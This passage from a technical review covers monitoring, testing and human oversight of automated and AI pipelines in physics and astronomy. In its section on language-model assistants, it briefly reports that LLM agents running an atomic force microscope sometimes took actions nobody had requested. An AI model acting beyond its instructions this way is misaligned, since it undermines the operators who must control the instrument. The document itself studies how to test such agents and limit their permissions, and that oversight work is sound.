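Deliberate changes to an instrument also cause drift. At the Spallation Neutron Source, Rajput and colleagues reduced each beam pulse to its median, and even this single number shifted when operators changed the beam settings. If the median shifted while the settings stayed the same, the team would have reason to look for worn equipment.

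Large samples cause more false alarms from harmless drift. With a million events in each sample, the limit on D falls to 0.0028, and almost any difference between two nights will exceed it. The team should instead base the limit on the values of D it has seen between healthy periods, rather than on the probability of a chance result.

Drift statistics can also miss serious failures. Suppose supernovae make up 1% of the spots a classifier scores, and the classifier starts giving them all low scores. A change to 1% of a sample can alter D by at most 0.01, far below the limit of 0.028 for 10,000 events. Completeness for supernovae could therefore drop to zero without visible drift.

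Testing each input separately has a similar weakness. If somebody swaps the cables of two similar detector channels, the distribution in each channel stays the same, but every hit in them now has the wrong position. Drift statistics are therefore best for finding changes that affect much of the data. (A team can apply them to the threshold set by an adaptive controller as well.)

### Reference samples

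A reference sample lets a team examine events that the pipeline would normally reject. At CMS, the randomly triggered zero-bias data serve this purpose.

These data are well suited to measuring how often a trigger fires. *Design and FPGA Implementation of WOMBAT* (2025) uses them to estimate the rate of a proposed neural-network trigger, much as Zipper's team did for AXOL1TL. The long run that Emami and colleagues studied contains 1.99 million such events. A trigger that accepts one in 400 would pass about 5,000 of them, enough to measure its rate to within about 1.4%.

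The same sample would probably contain no examples of a process that occurs once in ten million crossings, so it cannot show whether the trigger rejects every such event.

Physicists can get a larger sample by using events that another trigger selected for an unrelated reason. *The LHCb Experiment* (2026) explains how LHCb did this with its original hardware trigger, which recorded the particles behind each decision. Some events containing the decay of interest passed because of other particles in the collision, so LHCb would have kept them anyway. The completeness is then

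ε = N(passed on both) / N(passed on other particles)

where "both" means that the decay's own particles would also have been enough. If 2,000 events passed because of other particles and 1,700 of those also passed because of the decay, the completeness is 85%.

CMS uses a related method for a trigger that looks for long-lived particles decaying in its muon detectors. Physicists have never observed such a particle, so *High Multiplicity Trigger for Long-Lived Particles in CMS detector* (2026) substitutes muons that radiate energy and leave similar clusters of hits. An ordinary muon trigger selects these events, and the physicists count how many would also have passed the new trigger. The result applies to long-lived particles only if their clusters resemble the muons' closely enough.

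The same reasoning gives a rough check on GstLAL. Its uploads passed the significance threshold for 242 of the 254 accepted candidates, or 95%. But for 75 of those 242, no other search's upload passed, so the network might not have counted them without GstLAL. Excluding them from both numbers leaves 167 of 179, or 93%. Even this is probably too high, because the signals that other searches find are also likely to be the easiest for GstLAL to find.

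Using one trigger to estimate the completeness of another fails when the same fault affects both. If a dead detector region removes the same events from both triggers, those events are missing from both the numerator and the denominator, and the calculated completeness may hardly change. A random trigger would at least record the affected collisions.

### Continuous injections

CHIME, a radio telescope in British Columbia, uses injection tests in its search for fast radio bursts, which are millisecond flashes of radio waves, mostly from distant galaxies. It observes the sky with 1,024 fixed beams. *The Second CHIME/FRB Catalog of Fast Radio Bursts* (Abbott, Andersen and colleagues, 2026) lists 4,539 bursts that the telescope detected between July 2018 and September 2023.

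Phones, broadcasts and aircraft can produce signals that look like fast radio bursts. According to *Mitigating radio frequency interference in CHIME/FRB real-time intensity data* (2022), interference lasting only about 10 milliseconds could cause thousands of false positives. The CHIME/FRB software therefore masks interference before it searches for bursts, and trained classifiers remove more of it afterwards.

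*An Injection System for the CHIME/FRB Experiment* (Merryfield, Tendulkar and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for testing the telescope's search for fast radio bursts. The software copies live data from four beams to a separate computer and adds artificial bursts to the copy, so the tests cannot corrupt the real search. It labels the copied beams with false numbers so that nobody mistakes an injection for a discovery. When the search reports a burst, another program compares its arrival time and dispersion (the delay between high and low frequencies) with a list of recent injections, and any injection without a match counts as missed.

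In August and September 2020, the team injected about 85,000 bursts, and the pipeline detected about 30,000. Many of the injected bursts were faint, so this ratio does not measure the survey's completeness. The results for different kinds of burst were more informative. The pipeline groups its detections by duration, and in the longest group (roughly 16 to 47 milliseconds), the classifiers labelled about 75% of the injected bursts as interference.

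The cause was the training data. The examples of real signals were mostly pulses from pulsars, spinning neutron stars whose pulses are usually short, while the examples of interference included many long signals reflected from aircraft. The classifiers therefore learned to treat long pulses as interference and rejected many bursts that gas had smeared out on their way to Earth. Merryfield and colleagues conclude that many such bursts probably remain undetected, and they planned to retrain the classifiers with a wider range of examples.

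The team also used injections to monitor sensitivity as the interference changed and as retrained filters went into service. The injected bursts don't have to match the real population for this. If the mixture of injected bursts stays the same from week to week, a drop in the fraction recovered is a warning, whatever the normal value is. People on shift use GstLAL's live injections in the same way, tracking how many the search recovers.

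A much larger campaign in September 2025 shows some practical limits. McGregor, Hessels and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing the Observed Fast Radio Burst Population with the CHIME/FRB Selection Function*, report 587,367 injections in five days, of which the pipeline detected 130,763. If bursts arrive too quickly, the software starts masking them as interference, and the test changes the behaviour it is supposed to measure. As a precaution, the team also switched off several later stages, including public alerts and most of the archiving, so a fault in those stages would not have affected the results.

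Injection tests miss any failure that occurs before the injections enter the data. CHIME's software adds artificial bursts after the antenna signals have been combined into beams, so the test will not reveal a broken antenna unless the damage also changes the noise. The artificial bursts have a single smooth peak, whereas some real ones have several. The injections also do not test the final decision about each real burst, which people make.

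### Known sources

Some natural sources are steady enough to serve as test signals for the whole instrument, from the antenna onwards. CHIME monitors known pulsars in our galaxy, and *New Candidate Activity Periods from FRB 20240209A and Repeating Fast Radio Burst* (2026) uses their signal-to-noise ratios to estimate the telescope's noise level each day. The estimate changes with calibration, weather and interference.

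That paper's search for sources that produce bursts at regular intervals depends on the daily estimate. One known source, FRB 20180916B, is active on a 16.3-day cycle. A drop in sensitivity could make a source seem quiet when it is not, and an uptime record would not show the drop. Abbott and colleagues allow for the same problem when they calculate how long the telescope observed each part of the sky, by counting only the time when the system was running at its normal sensitivity.

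The cycle also shows why a repeating burst source is a poor reference. If FRB 20180916B produces no bursts for several days, the telescope may still be working perfectly. The total number of bursts from all sources is steadier, but CHIME detects only about 1,000 a year, or about 83 a month. The monthly count varies by about nine by chance, so a 10% drop would be hard to see in any single month.

A constant detection rate also requires constant selection rules. CHIME lowered its usual detection threshold in steps from 10 to 8.5 times the noise between 2018 and 2019. If the sources are spread evenly through space, the number detected above a threshold S is proportional to S^(−1.5), so this change alone would raise the detection rate by about 28%. An increase like that could hide a loss of sensitivity elsewhere in the pipeline.

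Known sources can also reveal errors in calibration. In September 2024, while LIGO's Hanford detector was miscalibrated, the network recorded a strong signal from two merging black holes. Physicists know the shape of such signals well, and *GWTC-5.0* reports that they used this one to measure the calibration error and confirm the detector's own measurements. This was the first time they could do so with a real signal. But signals that strong are too rare for routine monitoring.

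A known source tests the pipeline only for signals like its own. Pulsar pulses are mostly short, and CHIME's classifiers were trained on them as examples of real signals. The pulsars could appear at their normal strength every day while the classifiers rejected most of the long bursts. Injections exposed that failure, but the pulsars are better for detecting antenna problems.

### How many reference events a team needs

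A team that checks completeness with real events has to wait until enough of them arrive. Suppose that the pipeline normally keeps a fraction p₀ of real events and the team wants to notice a fall to p₁. The approximate number of true reference events needed is

n = [(z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

Here z_α determines the chance of a false alarm and is 3.09 for a one-sided chance of 0.1%. The power, or the chance of detecting a real fall of this size, is determined by z_β, which is 1.28 for 90% power.

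For a fall from 95% to 70%, the two terms in the numerator are 0.673 and 0.587. Their sum divided by 0.25 is 5.04, which squares to 25.4, so the team needs about 26 events. For a fall to 90%, the sum is 1.058 and the divisor is 0.05, so the team needs about 448. If one suitable event arrives each night, the team can detect the larger fall in under a month but needs over a year to detect the smaller one.

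The formula is less accurate for small samples. With 26 events, it sets the alarm at five misses, but a pipeline with 95% completeness has a 0.85% chance of missing five or more, over eight times the intended false-alarm chance. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution requires 37 events and an alarm at eight misses, so the wait is just over five weeks. For the smaller fall, the exact calculation requires about 500 events.

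Collecting enough events takes longer in gravitational-wave searches. The first part of the fourth observing run produced 86 strong candidates in 257 days, or about one every three days. At that rate, collecting 26 events would take about two and a half months, and collecting 448 would take 3.7 years, which is longer than the whole observing run. The team would still have to wait for the later analysis to show which candidates were real.

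To measure a pipeline's completeness, experts have to label a random sample of the spots detected by a telescope. If 1% of the spots are real objects, they would have to label about 2,600 to find 26 real objects, and 44,800 to find 448. Measuring completeness separately for each class takes even more labeling. If a tenth of the real objects are supernovae, finding the same number of supernovae would take ten times as many spots.

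Injections take far less time. At the average rate of CHIME's 2025 campaign, 448 injections would take about six minutes. If only a tenth of injections were bright enough for the pipeline to normally recover 95% of them, collecting 448 of these would take about an hour. It therefore makes sense to look for small changes with injections and to use the scarce real events mainly to check for large ones.

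### Repeated tests and alarm thresholds

False alarms add up over many nights as they do over many histograms. If a team runs one independent test every night with a 0.1% false-alarm chance, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 31%. With 50 monitors, it should expect about 18 false alarms a year. To reduce this to one a year, each test must have a false-alarm chance of 1 in 18,250. This raises z_α from 3.09 to 3.87 and increases the number of events needed:

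| Completeness falls from 95% to | Events needed, 0.1% false-alarm chance per test | Events needed, one false alarm a year from 50 nightly monitors |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 26 | 33 |
| 80% | 63 | 82 |
| 85% | 128 | 170 |
| 90% | 448 | 603 |

The stricter threshold lengthens the wait by a quarter to a third, which seems reasonable for 17 fewer false alarms a year. The size of the fall in completeness affects the wait much more. A team should therefore first decide how large a fall it can tolerate, then work out whether it will have enough reference events to detect it.

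A team will want to check its results after every new event instead of waiting for a complete batch. If one event arrives each night and the team tests the latest 26, successive tests share 25 events. False alarms then tend to come in runs, and the chance of at least one during the year is still far above 0.1%.

A cumulative-sum test avoids this problem because it allows a check after every event. The software keeps a running total that starts at zero and never goes below it. To detect a fall in completeness from 95% to 70%, it adds ln(0.30/0.05) = 1.79 for each reference event that the pipeline misses and subtracts 0.31 for each one the pipeline keeps. With the alarm set at 6.9, four misses in a row trigger it. False alarms are at least 1,000 events apart on average, or nearly three years at one event a night. If completeness falls to 70%, the alarm comes after roughly 20 events.

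The alarm threshold should also depend on what an alarm triggers. It should be strict if an alarm stops the search, because a false alarm then wastes observing time, but the team can accept more false alarms if each one only starts an hour of extra injections. With a false-alarm chance of 1% per test, by the same formula, 20 real events are enough to detect a fall to 70%, and 318 are enough to detect a fall to 90%.

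The extra injections can also help locate the fault. If the pipeline recovers fewer of them than usual, the problem probably lies in the software after the injection point. If it recovers the normal fraction but real events are still missing, the team should check the instrument and the earlier processing, and then consider whether the missing events are of a kind it has never injected.

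## Deciding where people must stay involved

When a monitor raises an alarm, somebody has to judge it and act. But a pipeline makes many decisions too fast for anyone to react, and often too many for anyone to review. What people can usefully do depends mainly on whether they have time to review a decision before it takes effect and whether they can undo it later.

| | Can be undone | Cannot be undone |
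|---|---|---|
| Time to look first | Audit a sample | Approve each case |
| No time to look first | Review soon after | Set limits in advance |

Having a person approve each case takes the most work, so it makes sense mainly for irreversible decisions. If a decision is reversible and not urgent, people can check a random sample and correct any errors they find. If a decision takes effect immediately, they can still review it soon afterwards if reversing it would still help. If reversing it would not help, they can only limit in advance what the software may do.

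| Decision | Time available | Can it be undone? | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware trigger rejects a collision | Microseconds | No | Set limits in advance |
| Gravitational-wave alert | About 30 seconds | Yes, by a retraction, but telescopes may already have moved | Review each one soon after |
| Telescope alert | One to two minutes | Mostly, because the images remain | Audit a sample and limit automatic follow-up |
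| Quality certificate | Days or weeks | Only until results that rely on it appear | Approve each list |

People cannot review every telescope alert soon after it goes out, although according to the first table they should. Reviewing the 800,000 alerts from Rubin's first public night at ten seconds each would take one person about 2,200 hours, or nearly 280 eight-hour shifts.

Follow-up observations are a separate decision because telescope time can't be recovered. Rehemtulla and colleagues report that supernova 2023tyk went from discovery to a published classification without human action. A survey that works this way can cap the number of automatic requests. With a limit of five a night, a faulty classifier wastes at most five observations before someone checks the results in the morning.

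A change in the instrument can also move a decision to another cell. In *Building an AI-native Research Ecosystem for Experimental Particle Physics*, Aarrestad, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2026) propose detectors that read out continuously and use AI to compress and prioritise the data instead of immediately rejecting most collisions. People could then correct some wrong decisions later, but they could not recover data lost in compression.

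### Vetting gravitational-wave alerts

The first public notice of a gravitational-wave candidate goes out before anyone has looked at it, and people then decide whether to retract it. For the GstLAL search, Adhicary and colleagues describe a weekly shift of three people: a lead, an intermediate responder and a trainee. When a candidate passes the threshold, they inspect a plot of frequency against time, check how the detectors were behaving, and confirm that the noise estimate and the uploads look right. Detector specialists assess the data, and experts called advocates accept the candidate as plausible or retract it.

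The reasons for five retractions show what counts as evidence. GstLAL alone had found all five candidates:

- One had a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 in the Livingston detector and only 2 in Hanford, with a feature in the Livingston data that looked like a noise burst.
- Another fell between two noise bursts at Hanford.
- For a third, both LIGO detectors had possible data problems, and the software that estimates a source's properties found no signal.
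- The fourth resembled a known type of artefact.
- The fifth coincided with poor data from Virgo.

Rejecting every candidate that only one search finds would be simpler than expert review, but it would have removed the 75 accepted candidates that depended on GstLAL alone.

People also have to check the links between automated systems. One candidate's own false-alarm rate was too high for the "significant" label, but it received the label because a program had matched it in time with a gamma-ray trigger from the Fermi satellite. The trigger turned out to be spurious, and the network issued no significant public alert.

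Adhicary and colleagues report the software's delays to a tenth of a second, but not how long people take to reach a verdict. The human delay matters almost as much as the verdict to an astronomer deciding whether to interrupt other observations.

Abac, Abouelfettouh and colleagues (2025), in *GWTC-4.0*, count 93 high-significance candidates in the first part of the fourth observing run, of which the network retracted 11. For the second part, *GWTC-5.0* gives 9 retractions among 114. Both catalogues also compare the live candidates with a later search of the stored data:

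| | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| High-significance live candidates | 93 | 114 |
| Retracted | 11 (12%) | 9 (8%) |
| Not retracted | 82 | 105 |
| Live candidates among the later search's strong ones | 77 | 94 |
| Strong candidates without high significance live | 9 | 10 |

The fall from 12% to 8% could easily be due to chance. The number of retractions is also close to the number of false alarms the threshold allows. Candidates counted as highly significant if their false-alarm rate was below one per 30 days, after accounting for several searches running at once. If the detectors had observed without a break, noise alone could have produced about eight such candidates in the first part and ten in the second.

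Adhicary and colleagues count 89 candidates and 7 rejections in the first part of the run, four fewer of each than the catalogue. They count by a database label that four of the retracted candidates probably never received. This may also be why they give only 17 rejections for the whole run, while the catalogue figures add up to 20 for the first two parts.

Retractions leave out two kinds of mistake. One is accepting a candidate that later looks like noise. Assuming no retracted candidate later entered the strong set, 5 of the 82 accepted candidates in the first part and 11 of the 105 in the second failed to reach it. Some of these 16 may be real but weak signals. However, at least two accepted candidates from the first part dropped so far in significance that they did not enter the catalogue.

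People also never vet signals that the live searches rank too low, so vetting can remove false alerts from the list but cannot add the missed signals. There were 19 strong candidates of this kind, almost as many as the 20 retractions.

Some evidence suggests that experts seldom reject a real signal. None of the nine candidates retracted in the second part reappeared in the later search, even with a limit as loose as two false alarms a day. The check is not fully independent, because a noise burst that misled the experts could also hide a signal from the later search.

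Three of those nine came from early-warning searches, which try to detect a signal before the merger, and the full searches found no matching signals. Software could probably make that comparison and leave the other six, which needed judgement, to people.

### The dispute over the A-Lab's new materials

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory is an autonomous laboratory where robots mix powders, heat them and measure the products. Its targets are crystals that calculations predict to be stable. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

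The software identified the products by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged, so each structure produces a characteristic pattern of peaks. In Rietveld refinement, software adjusts a model of the structure until the calculated pattern fits the measured one. A good fit supports the model, but a different structure may fit just as well.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the A-Lab's results and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. They considered automated refinement unreliable and argued that about two-thirds of the products were probably known compounds in which different elements share the same positions at random. The predictions had assigned each element its own positions, so the software compared the measurements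 with an ordered structure that might never have formed.

*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) explains that powder diffraction can reveal this kind of disorder only if somebody fits both an ordered and a disordered model. A database search is also not enough to show that a compound is new, because a compound missing from the main database of crystal structures may still appear in the literature. In another project, a generative model proposed a compound that chemists had first made in 1971.

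Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab research, replied that a person could refine the structures better, but that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a 2026 correction upheld the original conclusion for 36 of the 40 reported successes and classed the other four as inconclusive. The correction also narrowed "new" to mean new to the platform that made the predictions.

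In the correction, the A-Lab team therefore defends most of the syntheses but gives up much of its claim to have discovered new materials. Some of the disagreement remains. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) examined 35 of the A-Lab's reported products and found that 22 have a disordered relative that other chemists had already reported. This doesn't prove that the A-Lab made the disordered version each time, but it makes it less likely that those products were new. The paper's software found the same disordered relative as Leeman and colleagues in 16 of the 22 cases, so an automatic check could have flagged this possibility before publication.

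The A-Lab could have had an expert approve every product. It reported a little over two successes a day, the powders still existed, and nothing had to happen within seconds. Even a small audit would probably have exposed the main problem. If 22 of 35 products share a weakness, a random sample of five includes at least one of them 99.6% of the time. The same audit would be much worse at finding rare errors. If four of 40 products were doubtful, it would include at least one of them only 43% of the time.

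An audit also needs a test that the software has not already run. A chemist who only confirmed that the ordered model fitted would have passed most of the products. *Open Catalyst Experiments 2024 (OCx24)* (2024) checked its samples with X-ray diffraction and a measurement of the elements present. It warns that a sample can match the target on both and still not be the target, but it found the two measurements effective for recognising failures. A laboratory could therefore let software reject samples and have experts approve the claimed successes.

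### How often reviewers miss a mistake

Each of these roles depends on a person noticing the mistake when they look at a wrong decision. Experiments in other fields suggest that people often don't, especially after software has given its answer, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had an automatic aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

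Experience helps reviewers catch a classifier's mistakes, but even very experienced reviewers can miss many of them. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed 27 radiologists breast X-rays with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, very experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time, and inexperienced ones 80%. When it was wrong, the figures dropped to 46% and 20%. If a classifier made five mistakes in 100 cases and reviewers corrected them at these rates, about three mistakes would remain after review by very experienced reviewers, and four after review by inexperienced ones.

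Rare faults are also harder to notice. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for objects in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. About a tenth of gravitational-wave candidates are retracted, so the people who vet them see bad ones fairly often. Faults are harder to notice for someone checking detector data of which 2% is bad.

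False alarms also wear people down. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day in intensive care and found that 89% of the heart-rhythm alarms they checked were false. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) found that nurses in a children's hospital responded more slowly when they had received more unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours.

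These figures come from hospitals, simulators and pictures on a screen, so we cannot use them to predict the error rate in a control room. Adhicary and colleagues describe tired responders, night-time alerts and different reactions to similar faults, but do not measure how often these led to a mistake.

A team can test its reviewers much as it tests its software. In September 2010, a few members of the LIGO and Virgo collaborations secretly injected an artificial signal into the detectors. The live search found it within minutes, and the collaborations checked it for months and prepared a paper before they learned in March 2011 that it was a test. This showed that people would accept a convincing signal. To test whether they also reject noise, a team could mix old noise bursts with misleadingly good scores into the candidates for review, preferably during the day.

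It should also help to have reviewers record their own verdict before they see the software's. This takes longer, so a team might do it only for the audited sample.

### Models that learn from shifters

A quality monitor can refer only uncertain cases to a person. Anzalone describes software that either classifies each histogram or refers it to the shifter, balancing accuracy against the shifter's effort.

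Suppose that accepting a bad histogram costs 50 units, rejecting a good one costs 10 and asking a person costs 1. If the software estimates a probability p that the histogram is bad, accepting it has an expected cost of 50p and rejecting it 10(1 − p). Asking is cheapest when both exceed 1, which is the case for p between 0.02 and 0.9. Below 0.02 the software should accept the histogram, and above 0.9 it should reject it. (This assumes that the shifter is always right.)

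The shifter's answers can then become training data. Jullian Parra, García Pardiñas and colleagues (2024) tried this with reinforcement learning in *Human-in-the-loop Reinforcement Learning for Data Quality Monitoring in Particle Physics Experiments*. On simplified artificial data, their system learned to monitor continuously and to request human input only when needed. It also averaged out random mistakes in the labels, so it could become more accurate than the people who trained it.

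Asking more shifters helps to the extent that their mistakes are independent. If each is independently wrong 10% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time and a majority of five 0.9%. But if they all learned from the same outdated manual and misread the same histogram, more answers make the model more confident in the wrong one. Rubin's classifier had this problem because people tended to label faint detections as artefacts, and it learned to do the same.

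If shifters check only the histograms the model is unsure about, they will also miss faults that it confidently misclassifies. For example, a new kind of fault that the model gives a probability of 0.005 would never reach a shifter for correction. The team should send shifters a random sample of the confident cases too. Sampling one in a hundred would add 100 checks for every 10,000 of these histograms. Shifters should label them without seeing the model's output, because automation bias would otherwise lead them to repeat its mistakes in the labels.

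### Language-model assistants and the tenfold saving

Aarrestad and colleagues want to go much further in their plan for American particle physics, which draws partly on more than 100 contributions by physicists. They describe present operations as fragile: hundreds of experts support a large detector around the clock, people review thousands of histograms by hand, and calibration can occupy more than 100 people for months or years. Teams often discover problems months after taking the data.

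Under the plan, calibration and data quality would take a tenth of the staff effort, calibration cycles would be ten times faster, and downtime would fall by up to 50%. The passage cites no measurement for the factor of ten, so it is best read as a target. The paper also argues for a national programme with at least 120 full-time positions, which gives its writers a reason to be ambitious.

Suppose a team spends 100 hours a week on data quality, 70 of them looking at histograms and 30 investigating faults. Software that took over all the histograms would leave 30 hours of work, a little more than a threefold reduction. To reach the target of a tenfold reduction, it would also have to do two-thirds of the investigations without creating new work through false alarms.

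Language-model assistants are meant to help with the investigations. Aarrestad and colleagues envisage a program that would combine live detector readings with logbooks and manuals, show shifters how earlier teams handled a similar problem, and reduce calls to experts. They warn that without training on the experiment's internal information, such a program may produce made-up answers. The GstLAL team has a similar idea for an assistant that would answer questions about the logs and eventually carry out routine operations.

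So far, the evidence supports smaller savings. Adhicary and colleagues say that GstLAL's Sherlog program reduced the workload, but they don't say how many hours it saved. They also say that diagnosing new problems still depends on experienced people. The learned scheduler at the Blanco telescope has controlled the instrument for part of one night.

Neither Aarrestad and colleagues nor Adhicary and colleagues report an error rate for an AI agent that runs an instrument. In *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*, Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) tested language-model agents on an atomic force microscope, which maps a surface with a tiny tip. The agents could operate the microscope, but they struggled with some basic tasks and sometimes took actions nobody had requested. Newer models are much more capable, so the failure rates are out of date, but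 the unrequested actions are still a reason to test any new agent on the instrument it will run.

Such a test needs many trials. If an agent performs 300 operations without a harmful mistake, its true rate of harmful mistakes could still be as high as 1%. At 50 operations a day, that would average one harmful mistake every two days.

Until a team has such figures, it can choose the agent's permissions using the same table it uses for other decisions. An agent that searches the logs and suggests a cause changes nothing. It might also be allowed to restart a stalled job, and a person can review the restart soon afterwards. It should not change a trigger threshold unless people have set firm limits on the change.

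### Who may stop, override or roll back

The EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, does not apply to AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Laboratories therefore have to write their own rules for these systems.

Experience with GstLAL suggests that the rules should assign each fault to a named person. Adhicary and colleagues found that faults were fixed more efficiently when one person was responsible than when several shared the job. The responders also lacked a consistent way to rank faults by urgency, which sometimes delayed their response.

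Anyone on shift should be able to stop an automated decision, because waiting for permission can cost more than a false alarm. Aarrestad and colleagues put an hour of detector downtime at roughly $300,000 in lost physics, so a ten-minute stop costs about $50,000. The unnoticed noisy channel in the earlier example wasted about an hour and three quarters' worth of data, or $525,000. By these rough figures, a ten-minute stop that would reveal such a fault is worth making when the chance of a real fault is above about one in ten, so a shifter needn't be certain before stopping.

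Restarting a pipeline requires more caution than stopping it, because a pipeline that restarts with the fault still in place goes on making wrong decisions. Sherlog could automatically shut down the GstLAL analysis before scheduled maintenance, but the team is still planning an automatic restart.

An override changes a single decision or setting while the pipeline keeps running, for example when an expert accepts a candidate that the software rejected. Whoever makes the override should record a reason, and a changed setting should expire at the end of the shift unless somebody renews it. Silenced alarms should follow the same rules. GstLAL's responders switch off alerts for parts of the system they are working on, which prevents false alarms but could hide a real fault if nobody switched the alerts back on.

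The shift leader should be free to roll a pipeline back to an earlier working version without a meeting, as long as that version passed its acceptance tests and still suits the instrument. GstLAL keeps rolling backups of its important files for quick recovery, and its team tests changes in parallel analyses before applying them to the live search.

The older model also needs its own thresholds and calibration. For example, version 0.2 of Rubin's classifier needed a much lower threshold than version 0.3 to balance purity and completeness on the same test. If someone restored the older model but kept the newer threshold, the pipeline would still run normally, but it would discard more real objects than intended for either version.

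## Tracing and repairing affected data

Restoring an earlier model stops a pipeline from making new mistakes, but the old ones remain in the data and perhaps in published results. The team still has to find out when the fault began, list the data it affected, reprocess whatever they stored, correct the rest by calculation and tell users. All of this depends on records the team must have kept before anything went wrong.

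### What to record

A provenance record links each piece of data to the model, settings, calibration and software that processed it. The table shows how Rubin keeps each part of the record, based mostly on AlSayyad and colleagues' description.

| Record | Why the team needs it | Rubin's method |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | To restore a good model or rerun the faulty one | A model package with the network's code, weights and descriptive data |
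| Thresholds and other settings | To work out what the pipeline would have kept | A history of changes to each setting |
| Calibration | To separate a model fault from an instrument fault | Calibration files that the team verifies, then certifies for use |
| Software version | To reproduce old results | A saved copy of the software environment for each release, with exact versions |
| Period of use | To list the affected data | The dates on which each classifier went live |

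The dates when a model version was in use show which data a fault in that version could have affected. Version 0.2 of Rubin's classifier scored live images from 18 February to 9 July 2026, so anyone who finds a fault in that version knows which nights to check.

Rubin's data store, the Butler, identifies each dataset by its type, the processing run that produced it and coordinates such as the detector and exposure. It rejects a second dataset that matches on all three, so a reprocessed image has to go into a new run, and the old image remains available for comparison. The classifier can load its model package from the Butler or from an ordinary disk. The Butler seems safer, because somebody could replace a weights file on a disk without changing its name.

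### Going back to a working version

Whoever stops the pipeline should save the faulty set-up before replacing it, because the team will need to run it again to measure what it missed.

Restoring the earlier model and its matching settings does not remove the faulty model's output from shared databases. Rubin's alert database stores a history for each object, and the live system uses these histories to interpret the next image of the same field. Findeisen and colleagues therefore consider it safe to retry processing an image after a technical failure only if the first attempt had not yet updated the database. They expect that people will have to make some repairs to the histories, and plan a daytime service for those cases.

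During a fault that lasts for weeks, the classifier may wrongly reject the first detections of a supernova, so the supernova's recorded history starts too late. To repair it, the pipeline has to rerun everything in order from the first affected image. Rubin's yearly processing avoids this problem by loading all the detections in a patch of sky and matching them together.

### Dating the fault

Suppose a team finds a fault on day 40, and the pipeline last passed a check on day 12. Data from the 28 days in between are suspect, and the pipeline kept 10,000 events of one kind during that time.

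The check on day 12 may have missed the fault. If it used 20 reference events and the pipeline had to keep at least 15 to pass, a pipeline with 60% completeness would still pass about 13% of the time. If the check was that weak, the team should test some earlier days too.

The quickest way to date a fault is to check the log for any model, setting or calibration introduced during the suspect period. Monitoring records can also help. Benslama's ARGUS stores each warning flag with the rule that raised it and the values at the time, so a team can look up when a channel first crossed a limit. Benslama warns against comparing raw counts from different runs, because monitoring often uses only a sample of the data and the sample size varies. Ratios and rates per sampled event are comparable.

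If the log shows nothing and the raw data still exist, the team can add artificial events to the data from day 26, run the pipeline exactly as it was that day and measure its completeness. If completeness is low, the fault had already begun by then; otherwise it began later. Each test halves the range, so five tests narrow 28 days down to one. This works only if the fault persisted once it began. If it came and went, the team has to test each day's data.

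Without raw data, the team has to rely on the events the pipeline kept. If completeness fell from 90% to 60% halfway through the period and the true rate was steady, the number kept would drop from about 429 a day to 286. Chance alone would change the daily number by about 21, so the date of the drop would be clear if the team allows for bad weather and other interruptions.

### Listing what the fault affected

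The affected data include everything later made from the faulty output. Rubin's software plans its processing as a graph of tasks, each with its inputs and outputs. A team can follow such a graph forward from an affected image to find every product that used it. The graph for one part of a yearly release can contain millions of tasks, so software should do the tracing.

Some affected products are not recorded in the graph. The team may have used data from the suspect days to train the next model, update a noise estimate or set a new reference for monitoring. Any of these could reintroduce the fault after the repair.

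### Settings that change every few minutes

An adaptive controller, such as the self-driving trigger, makes the record harder to keep. Emami and colleagues explain that detector and trigger settings normally stay stable during an LHC run, so the run number is enough to look up the thresholds. Their controller updates about every 12 minutes, which would produce 3,360 settings in 28 days of continuous running.

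Storing that many numbers is easy. *Open Data from LIGO, Virgo, and KAGRA* (2026) reports that LIGO already estimates its calibration error every hour, which could mean up to 7,000 estimates over the 293 days of the second part of the fourth observing run. Using the record correctly is harder, because completeness changes with each threshold and the team has to correct each interval separately.

Correcting a run's event count by its average completeness can give the wrong total, because the controller sets its highest thresholds early in a fill, when there are the most events. Suppose the first half of a run contains 1,500 real events and the trigger keeps 50% of them, while the second half contains 500 and the trigger keeps 90%. The trigger keeps 750 + 450 = 1,200 events in all. Dividing this by the average completeness of 70% gives about 1,710, 14% below the true total of 2,000. Dividing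 each half's count by its own completeness and adding the results gives 2,000.

The trigger can write an identifier for the current setting into each event, so that events aren't matched to the wrong setting when an update takes effect slightly late. Rollback needs a different rule from restoring an earlier threshold, because a threshold that suited the start of a fill is too high a few hours later. A team could keep one tested set of fixed thresholds to use whenever it switches the controller off.

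### Correcting the count

If the team cannot reprocess the data, it can still correct the total. The estimated true number of events is

N = K × P / ε

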